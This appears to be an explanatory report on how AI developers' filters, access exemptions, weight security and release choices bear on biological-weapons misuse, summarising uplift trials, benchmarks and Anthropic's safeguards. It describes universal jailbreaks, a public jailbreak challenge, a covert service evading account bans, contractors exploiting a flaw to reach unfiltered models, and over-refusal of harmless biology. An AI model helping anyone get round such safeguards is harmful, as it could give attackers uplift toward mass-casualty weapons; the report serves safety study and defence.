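# How AI developers' security and release decisions can create biological misuse risk

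## What a developer controls, and how its decisions can lead to biological harm

Large language models learn from huge collections of text and can then answer questions, write code and advise on technical work. Some of the biology they learn would help a person who wanted to make a biological weapon, meaning a disease-causing organism or a toxin used to hurt people. Developers were already testing their models for this danger by 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released new models with extra safeguards in 2025. They added the safeguards because their tests had not ruled out that the models could help a novice build such a weapon, though the tests had not proved it either.

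The developer partly controls whether a dangerous person gets such help. It decides who holds a copy of the model, what filters to apply, whom to exempt from them, and when and to whom to release the model. It does not control users' motives, the trade in laboratory equipment, or what a competitor's model will answer. Developers of biological AI tools, which learn from DNA or protein data, face similar decisions. Anyone can download most of these tools.

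### Weights, filters and exemptions

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Anthropic's Claude 4 is a hosted model, which users can reach only through servers that the company or a cloud provider runs. They use it in a chat application or through an API, which lets other software send requests using a secret key. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can monitor traffic, change the filters and close accounts, but the developer can do none of this for a model that someone has downloaded.

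Developers protect hosted models with several layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as one for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A blocking classifier is a separate AI filter that reads requests and answers and stops those on dangerous topics. Developers must decide how strict to make it, because a stricter classifier stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained the classifier on its Fable 5 model in August 2026 to let through more harmless biology questions, while still stopping harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm.

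A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden questions. Bengio and colleagues mention one public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that widely known universal jailbreaks can defeat the refusals of most current models when no classifier protects them. Much of the protection therefore comes from the classifier, and a model without one is more vulnerable than its refusals suggest.

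Some people, such as vaccine researchers, have good reason to use a model with fewer restrictions. Vetted access lets them do so after checks on who they are and what they do. Testers may need a reduced-refusal model (also called "helpful-only"), a version trained to refuse less. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes giving trial participants a version of Claude without safeguards and up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Such trials aim to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources, such as the internet.

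### Why biological weapons get separate treatment

Safety policies have often grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic limited its February analysis to chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed their development much more than that of radiological or nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

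Anthropic gives pathogens that could cause a pandemic priority over chemical weapons. A chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, and each would give the authorities a chance to step in. A pathogen can spread far beyond the place where it was released, there may be little warning, and robust defences are hard to build. To illustrate the possible scale, the company cites a 2020 United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world nearly $8.5 trillion in output over two years. When the potential harm is that large, even a modest rise in a small probability can matter, though the probability itself is very uncertain. Anthropic describes these scenarios as low-probability and high-impact, and says that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

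A model cannot supply everything an attacker needs. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think most novices would still be stopped by the difficulty of getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Such procedures involve tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and find that AI has so far helped more with computer work than with laboratory work; in a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

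Brent and McKelvey (2025) question whether these obstacles will hold, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models can already guide a motivated user through developing a weapon. Anthropic says that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily bought laboratory machines have lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect people by default. The trial result is more direct evidence about hands-on skill, but it concerns novices using models that are now more than a year old, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or about how much a current model could help either group.

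### Who might use the help

*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes up an observation by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. The usual worry is that AI might give the skills to people who have only the intention. But a few people do have both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment.

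Most public filters are built to stop a novice or small group seeking a known agent. Anthropic expects such a project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers, spread over at least several weeks. If that is right, a brief lapse in the filters would help such a person much less than steady access would. The company says it is not confident in this expectation, because someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone.

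**For an expert-backed team seeking a novel agent**, the model would act more like an extra group of specialists, suggesting hypotheses and improving designs. The term "expert-backed" covers a wide range. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Lab, describes "moderately capable groups" as having hundreds of researchers with PhD-level skills and good but not state-of-the-art facilities, which is closer to a research institute than to a terrorist cell. Anthropic considers a novel weapon much harder to make than a known one. A catastrophe would require a team to attempt such a weapon, succeed in making it and then release it. The company judges this sequence highly unlikely but potentially far more damaging than COVID-19.

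**States** already employ experts and own laboratories, so a model adds proportionally less to what they can do. But Chan and colleagues point out that a small improvement may still matter more in absolute terms in a programme with specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities. States are also hard to recognise from their questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents five cases of working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, whose research could have served medicine or weapons. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm. It cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

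**A well-meaning but careless researcher** may let a dangerous organism escape while studying it. Chan and colleagues separate biosecurity, which concerns deliberate or unauthorised acts, from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. A model that speeds up risky experiments can make accidents more likely even when the user means no harm. One of Anthropic's September cases involved planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company notes that such research can help to spot a natural pandemic strain early but also creates opportunities for serious laboratory accidents.

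Any of these groups can include insiders. A laboratory employee may already have passed the checks that would stop an outsider, and model safeguards do little about that.

### Five routes from developer to harm

*Evading the public filters* is the route open to the most people because it requires only an ordinary account. In February, Anthropic considered a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely way for an attacker to get lasting help from its models, but it reported knowing of none that worked against its upgraded classifiers. Filters can also be partly effective, as in the bird flu case, where they kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimated that the help those models gave was mostly clerical.

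*Abusing vetted access* means misusing an exemption that the developer granted on purpose. An attacker might pass the checks under a false pretext or steal the API key of a customer who passed them honestly. A developer can grant many exemptions. The February report mentions a life sciences company with up to 10,000 available, a few hundred other exempt users, and a separate service for people with US security clearances.

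Developers also give model access to people who are not customers, such as employees, outside testers and contractors who rate answers for training. *Gaps in contractor or internal access* arise when these people can use a model without the filters that the developer meant to apply. The developer may not expect misuse through the tools these people use, and so may not check for it.

*Theft or copying of the model* takes it out of the developer's control. A thief who obtains the weights can remove the model's safeguards, run it privately, or pass it on. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them (distillation). The copy may have the original's dangerous knowledge without its filters.

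*Publication of the weights* has a similar result, but the developer chooses it. It lets researchers, small companies and everyone else study and adapt the model. Bengio and colleagues explain that safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model and that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. However, publication does not always add much danger. The relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other resources already make possible.

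The routes differ in how they can start and in what the developer can do afterwards.

| Route | Can it begin as an accident? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evading the public filters | Sometimes. A filter can fail or be missing from one service, but a jailbreak is deliberate | Mostly, by repairing the filter and closing accounts |
| Abusing vetted access | Sometimes. The developer can approve the wrong person, or a customer can leak a key | Mostly, by withdrawing the exemption or cancelling the key |
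| Gaps in contractor or internal access | Yes, typically through a wrong setting or an overlooked system | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Theft or copying of the model | The security lapse can be an accident; the taking is deliberate | No. Better security protects only the next model |
| Publication of the weights | Seldom. Release is normally a decision, though the developer may misjudge what the model can do | No |

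Even in the favourable rows, "reverse" has a limited meaning, because closing a gap ends future access but users keep the answers they have already received. Bans also do not always last. Anthropic's September report describes a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not operate. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. The service also used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse, so a stricter filter at one company moved some of the demand to another.

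### An accident needs a user

Accidental exposure occurs when an error makes a dangerous capability available without the intended safeguards. Deliberate misuse occurs when someone uses a model intending to cause harm, whether they were granted access, obtained it by deception or stole the model. Accidental exposure can lead to deliberate misuse. The exposure harms no one by itself, so the resulting harm depends on who then uses the model and for what purpose.

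A safeguard can fail for many people without causing any known harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's August risk report, a wrongly applied setting let roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms use models without blocking classifiers for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning biological misuse.

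For the same lapse to lead to an attack, one of those people would have had to want a weapon, discover that the filter was off, use the model long enough to benefit, and then overcome the laboratory obstacles that no model removes. Someone who steals weights to make a weapon already has that intent. One such theft could therefore be more dangerous than an error that exposes a model to thousands of ordinary contractors.

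Accidents still matter because an error can create an opening that someone later chooses to exploit, and that person may not be the kind of user the developer had in mind. The Next Web reports that in a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an API key and ran models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which could be reached this way for about two weeks with no blocking by biological classifiers.

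## Measuring how much a model would help an attacker

To decide how closely to guard a model, a developer first estimates how much it would help an attacker if it had no safeguards. Nobody can test this directly by having people try to make a weapon, so each test replaces part of the work with something safer, such as a quiz, a written plan or an experiment with a harmless virus.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025, distinguishes between ruling a danger out and ruling it in. A model that does badly on basic virology questions is unlikely to be much use to someone making a weapon, so a cheap test can be enough to rule the danger out. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because answering questions is only a small part of making a weapon. The developer then needs harder tests, often with human participants,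 which take longer and cost more.

### Testing the model by itself

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to solve problems that come up in virology experiments. Scientists answering questions in their own specialities average 22.1%. Anthropic reported a score of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 39.7%, though the company never considered that model dangerous enough to need its stronger protections. Anthropic now reports VCT scores only to follow the trend, because all its recent models beat the experts and the test can no longer rule out that a model needs those protections.

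Agent tasks are closer to real work because the model can search the web, write code and run biology software over many steps. In Anthropic's long virology tasks, the model has to design a workflow for acquiring a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols. Anthropic treats a score below 50% as reassuring, a score above 80% as a sign that the model has crossed the danger threshold, and anything between as a reason for more testing. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, against 55% and 63.5% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The models were given five attempts, which is reasonable for finding the upper limit of their ability, but a novice who got five different answers might not know which to trust.

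*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with biologists on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, getting a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The biologists, who had PhDs or similar experience, had up to five hours per task. OpenAI and Anthropic have used tasks from this benchmark to test their models before release.

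| | Designing fragments | Getting past screening | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1.00, but refused more than half | Refused every time | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.91 | Refused every time | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

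The robot scores come from a simulator, so Liu and colleagues also ran scripts on a real robot. o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, wrote the scripts and corrected its errors when given the error messages. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly.

The models' margin over the experts is probably misleading, though. The benchmark turns each problem into a programming exercise, but a biologist designing fragments would normally use dedicated software. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and some lost marks because of coding mistakes. Most of the models also did worst on the screening task, for which no published method exists.

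Refusals like those in the table hide what a model can do, so developers also test versions that refuse less. Developers who publish a model's weights may also test it after retraining it as an attacker might. The reduced-refusal versions do not always perform best. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the finished Claude 4 models scored higher.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker, can find dangers that a fixed set of questions would miss. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning the Claude 4 models, in both standard and reduced-refusal versions. Anthropic asked them to judge, without a set pass mark, whether releasing each model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, and that Sonnet 4 caused no important increase. Both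 models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Expert red-teaming may overstate the help a novice would get, because an expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer.

### Anthropic's two-day planning trial

An uplift trial tests how well ordinary people do a task with a model's help. In the bioweapon-planning trial described earlier, Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of eight to ten. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

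The control group scored 25% on average. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic says that the plans of participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, had substantially fewer critical failures, but every plan had some. A 63% score for a written plan therefore does not mean a 63% chance of making a weapon.

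Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk. Because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times, so no group could have reached the upper threshold. In practice only the lower threshold mattered, and Opus 4 fell just short of it.

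The company nevertheless released Opus 4 with its stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include blocking classifiers and tighter security for the weights. A model reaches the capability threshold for ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, but had not concluded that it did.

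That was a sensible reading of a small trial. The control and Opus 4 groups' averages each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8 times. The red-teamers were also worried about Opus 4, and one of its two virology scores was above 80%. Sonnet 4 was further from the threshold, so Anthropic kept it under the basic protections.

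Writing a plan is easier than making a weapon, and Anthropic acknowledges that such trials leave out materials, practical skill and persistence. To be cautious, it still judged the plans by much the same threshold it would use for real-world help. The trial does show a change from earlier models. A similar experiment from 2023, which Anthropic cites, found no significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone.

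Few companies had run similar trials at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. However, OpenAI had published a text-based study with human participants in 2024.

Anthropic later ran a trial on virology protocols. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, versus 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Newer models seem to remove some of the errors that made the 2025 plans unworkable, but a typical plan still had several critical failures.

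### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial with 153 participants mentioned earlier. The participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 had internet access only, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The funders were Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. They advised on the design but had no authority over it.

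Participants were given five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and no training except in safety and in using language models. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

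The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, so this result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

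Other results suggest some benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

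Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The estimate still makes a very large effect unlikely for these users and models. The available models included Opus 4, which gave an uplift of 2.53 times in the planning trial.

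### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Ho and Berg (2025) had already asked, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, whether companies' tests measured the risk of an amateur developing a weapon. The laboratory trial suggests several reasons why a model can score higher than virologists on a test and still do little to help a beginner.

Experts write the test questions. They use the right technical terms and include the details that matter, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

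Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people using the models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

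Novices can gain a great deal from a model when the whole task happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the fragment-design task from ABC-Bench, novices with models scored 0.778 and those without scored 0.167. The exception was a set of long virology problems, on which the model group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582. This fits the laboratory results reasonably well, in that the gains are largest when someone has already defined the problem and the end product is a file.

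The importance of tacit knowledge is harder to judge. A 2024 Anthropic pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Growing cells was also easier than Hong and colleagues expected, although people usually learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing a virus were much harder. Tacit knowledge seems to be a serious barrier at some steps and a weak one at others, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that it will or will not stop novices.

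The trial could also overstate or understate what a real attacker could achieve. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and let people attempt most steps separately, which made success easier. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and could now use much better models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

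### Turning scores into probabilities

A developer ultimately wants to know how much a model raises the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic says its test scores do not measure this directly because it does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and the tests use safer substitutes for the real tasks.

*Dual-use AI capabilities and the risk of bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, breaks the risk into parts to estimate separately: how many people attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed with and without the model, and how much harm a success would cause. Multiplying these estimates gives the expected harm.

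The risk a model adds depends on how many people attempt an attack, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten people a year try to cause an epidemic and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly risk is about 0.1%. A model that multiplies everyone's chance by 2.5 raises it to about 0.25%. If a hundred people try, the same model raises the risk from about 1% to about 2.5%. The added risk is ten times larger with a hundred attackers, even though the uplift is the same.

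Laboratory trials cannot show how many people would attempt a biological attack, and past attacks are a poor guide because they have been rare and have caused few casualties. The number may also rise if a model's availability persuades people to try who would otherwise have given up. Estimates of how much a model helps are uncertain too, because an improvement in people's scores for written plans, or in their success at growing cells, may not raise their chance of completing a weapon by the same factor.

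Another approach is to ask people to estimate the risk. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the VCT. It fell back to 0.4% if developers kept such models closed and well safeguarded and governments also required DNA orders to be screened.

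These experts evidently thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. But the 0.4% figure assumes both measures are in place, and an AI company controls only one of them. The forecasts also depend on a test that the laboratory trial gives some reason to distrust.

Forecasters have underestimated how fast models' test scores would rise and overestimated what novices would achieve. Most of the experts in the survey did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. The survey's percentages are best read as informed opinion with a wide margin for error.

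In February, Anthropic called its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", taking its safeguards into account. It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low but substantially uncertain. It does not publish a percentage of its own.

### Later models and a higher threshold

Since Opus 4, Anthropic has applied ASL-3 protections to any model with similar or greater general ability, which it judges from automated tests. In February it said it reserved the planning trial for weaker models, where the result could still change whether it applied those protections. Its entry for Opus 4.6 therefore repeated the 63% figure from Opus 4. This saves money, but it leaves the company with less evidence about how much more dangerous each new model is than the last.

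Anthropic has since turned its tests to a higher threshold, CB-2, whose wording it updated in August 2026. CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace or greatly speed up the experts needed to make a novel weapon. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with known weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

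Testing for CB-2 means comparing models with specialists. On one task, predicting what biological sequences do, Mythos Preview beat the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning and biology but did not consistently match the 90th.

Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on research problems for up to 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it often overestimated how new an idea was and cited work that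 was only loosely relevant.

The time savings are estimates by graders and participants, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision not to declare that Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that the company has not made clear what result would have changed it. In the 2025 planning trial, outsiders could at least compare the result with a published figure of 2.8. Mowshowitz also doubts that the current method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

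## Filters on publicly available models

Most of the tests above measure what a model can do without the safeguards that are active when the public uses a hosted model. An attacker with an ordinary account also has to get past the developer's rules, the model's refusals, the blocking classifiers and anyone who investigates the account. Developers look for weaknesses in these layers and repair the ones they find.

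### Rules and refusal training

Anthropic's usage policy forbids work on biological weapons, and the company does not offer its models in some countries. These rules do not stop people who are willing to break them, so they are useful mainly because they let the company close an account without proving what its owner intended. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic banned two toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region.

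Refusal training deals with people who simply ask for dangerous help. Widely known jailbreaks can defeat it on most models. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by training it further on their own data, so Anthropic filters that data and tests the resulting model, with a few low-risk exceptions. Refusals are the main technical safeguard on the company's weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepts this because it thinks even full access to those models would add little to the risk of a catastrophe.

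### Blocking classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are language models. To train one, the company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block, and generates artificial examples from it. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

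An attacker needs only one method that keeps working, so this average matters less than how hard such a method is to find. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Even people who had got answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one.

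Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed contained fewer of the expected details, on average, than answers from a reduced-refusal model. The comparison may overstate the difference, because participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough.

The challenge is only a rough guide to how well the biology filters work. It covered chemistry, and Anthropic warned that the classifiers it was about to deploy were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Both changes could make them easier to bypass.

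A classifier can also fail without a jailbreak, because of a fault or a wrong setting. Anthropic regularly sends the same test prompts through its own servers, Amazon's and Google's to check that all three block the same content. But in its February assessment, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms mentioned earlier, where the classifiers were off. The Next Web reports that the company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

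Even a working classifier blocks only the topics its developer has chosen. As of February, Anthropic's classifiers covered known weapons, but not everything that might help a well-resourced team make a novel one.

### Investigating accounts

A project can look dangerous as a whole even when each request looks harmless. Investigators can notice this by reading an account's activity over days or weeks. They can also consider who seems to own the account and where its traffic comes from.

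In 2025 Anthropic planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a newer plan to keep data from the most capable models for 30 days, so that the company can detect misuse spread over many requests. The plan would affect business customers who have "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their conversations. Thirty days of data would not cover a weapons project lasting months, but investigators might need to see only one suspicious part of it.

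A classifier can also give investigators the reason they need to look at an account. For example, a blocked grant application led Anthropic to the covert service for virologists mentioned earlier.

### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses instead of exploiting or selling them. Anthropic gives approved participants free access to a model and asks them to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions past its classifiers. In February it was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 in May 2025. Payments rise with the number of questions a method works on, so participants can still earn something for a partial success. On average, more than 100 people took part each month.

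The bounty works only if reporting a jailbreak is worth more than selling it. Anthropic hires firms to search criminal markets for jailbreaks and for stolen keys belonging to customers with classifier exemptions. If those firms found people selling jailbreaks for more than the bounty, Anthropic would know it was paying too little.

Government testers have also found weaknesses. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the testers developed one universal jailbreak, because a simple patch would have left similar attacks open. Commenting on the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels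 are. If he is right, a month with few bug bounty reports is weak evidence that the filters are sound.

A jailbreak remains usable until the developer fixes the weakness it exploits. In 2025 Anthropic said that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that it might need weeks or months to fix a more basic flaw. By February 2026 it had patched all but the most recent of the jailbreaks reported to it, though it admitted that this had taken longer than it had hoped.

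### Does an attacker need lasting access?

Slow fixes for jailbreaks matter less if a non-expert needs repeated help over months, as Anthropic assumed in February. A useful jailbreak would then have to last that long, work on most of the person's questions, and leave the model's answers detailed and correct.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. "Publicly known" meant that someone could find the method with an ordinary internet search. The result by February was better than predicted, as Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. The firms it had hired to search private forums had found none there either, though they may not have reached the forums where people would share one.

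An attacker could also find a jailbreak alone or buy one secretly. Anthropic thinks both are unlikely, because extensive testing has found only a few universal jailbreaks and a seller would have to keep the method from every buyer who might report it for the bounty.

The prediction alone would not be very reassuring. An attacker with access one day in every five to ten would have 9 to 18 days of it over a 90-day project, and could save up questions for those days. The argument therefore depends more on the finding that no public jailbreak appeared, or on the assumption that short periods of help are not enough.

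Anthropic's planning trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Within two days, participants using Opus 4 wrote much better plans than participants who had only the internet, though every plan still had critical failures.

Mowshowitz argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, and that a single conversation with a model could solve one of them. He argues that a model with poor strategic judgement could still help, because the attacker may have a good strategy but lack a particular piece of knowledge.

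The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports Anthropic's assumption. If eight weeks with the models did not help novices complete the central tasks, a few hours would probably have helped them even less. The assumption is therefore more plausible for a beginner, who meets a new difficulty at every step, than for a trained biologist who is stuck on one.

Anthropic's classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, so a person who needs only one answer still has to get past them. The company says it is less confident in its safeguards in such cases.

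### How 52 models respond to the same questions

Anthropic's evidence is mostly about its own models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models that ten developers released between 2022 and 2026. Fifteen specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts, which test whether a model refuses too little or too much.

| Type of prompt | Number | What the model should do |
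|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Research knowledge open to misuse | 149 | Refuse the public, but answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, some of it close to dangerous topics | 144 | Answer everyone |

The models refused anywhere from fewer than 10% to almost all of the prompts they should have refused. The strongest safeguards were on a few very capable models whose developers keep the weights private. Every open-weight model refused less than half of these prompts.

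Almost every model answered almost all the harmless prompts, and the lowest score was 75%. The most cautious models answered somewhat fewer, but the prompts they wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. SecureBio concludes that developers could reduce these mistakes by defining the boundary between harmless and dangerous prompts more clearly, without giving up much safety.

BioTIER shows how models respond to direct requests. SecureBio has not yet added tests of jailbreaks, questions in languages other than English, or the quality of the answers. A determined attacker might still jailbreak a model that refuses nearly every request, and a model that answers might give useless advice. There is no comparable measure for jailbreaks, though Anthropic has published a draft framework for rating their severity alongside details of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

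The scores can also change quickly. In the three months when SecureBio was finishing its paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a block to its API, and the model answered the harmless prompts as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A developer can evidently strengthen or weaken a model's protection long after releasing it, so a test from launch day may soon be out of date.

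### Five cases from Anthropic's biology investigations

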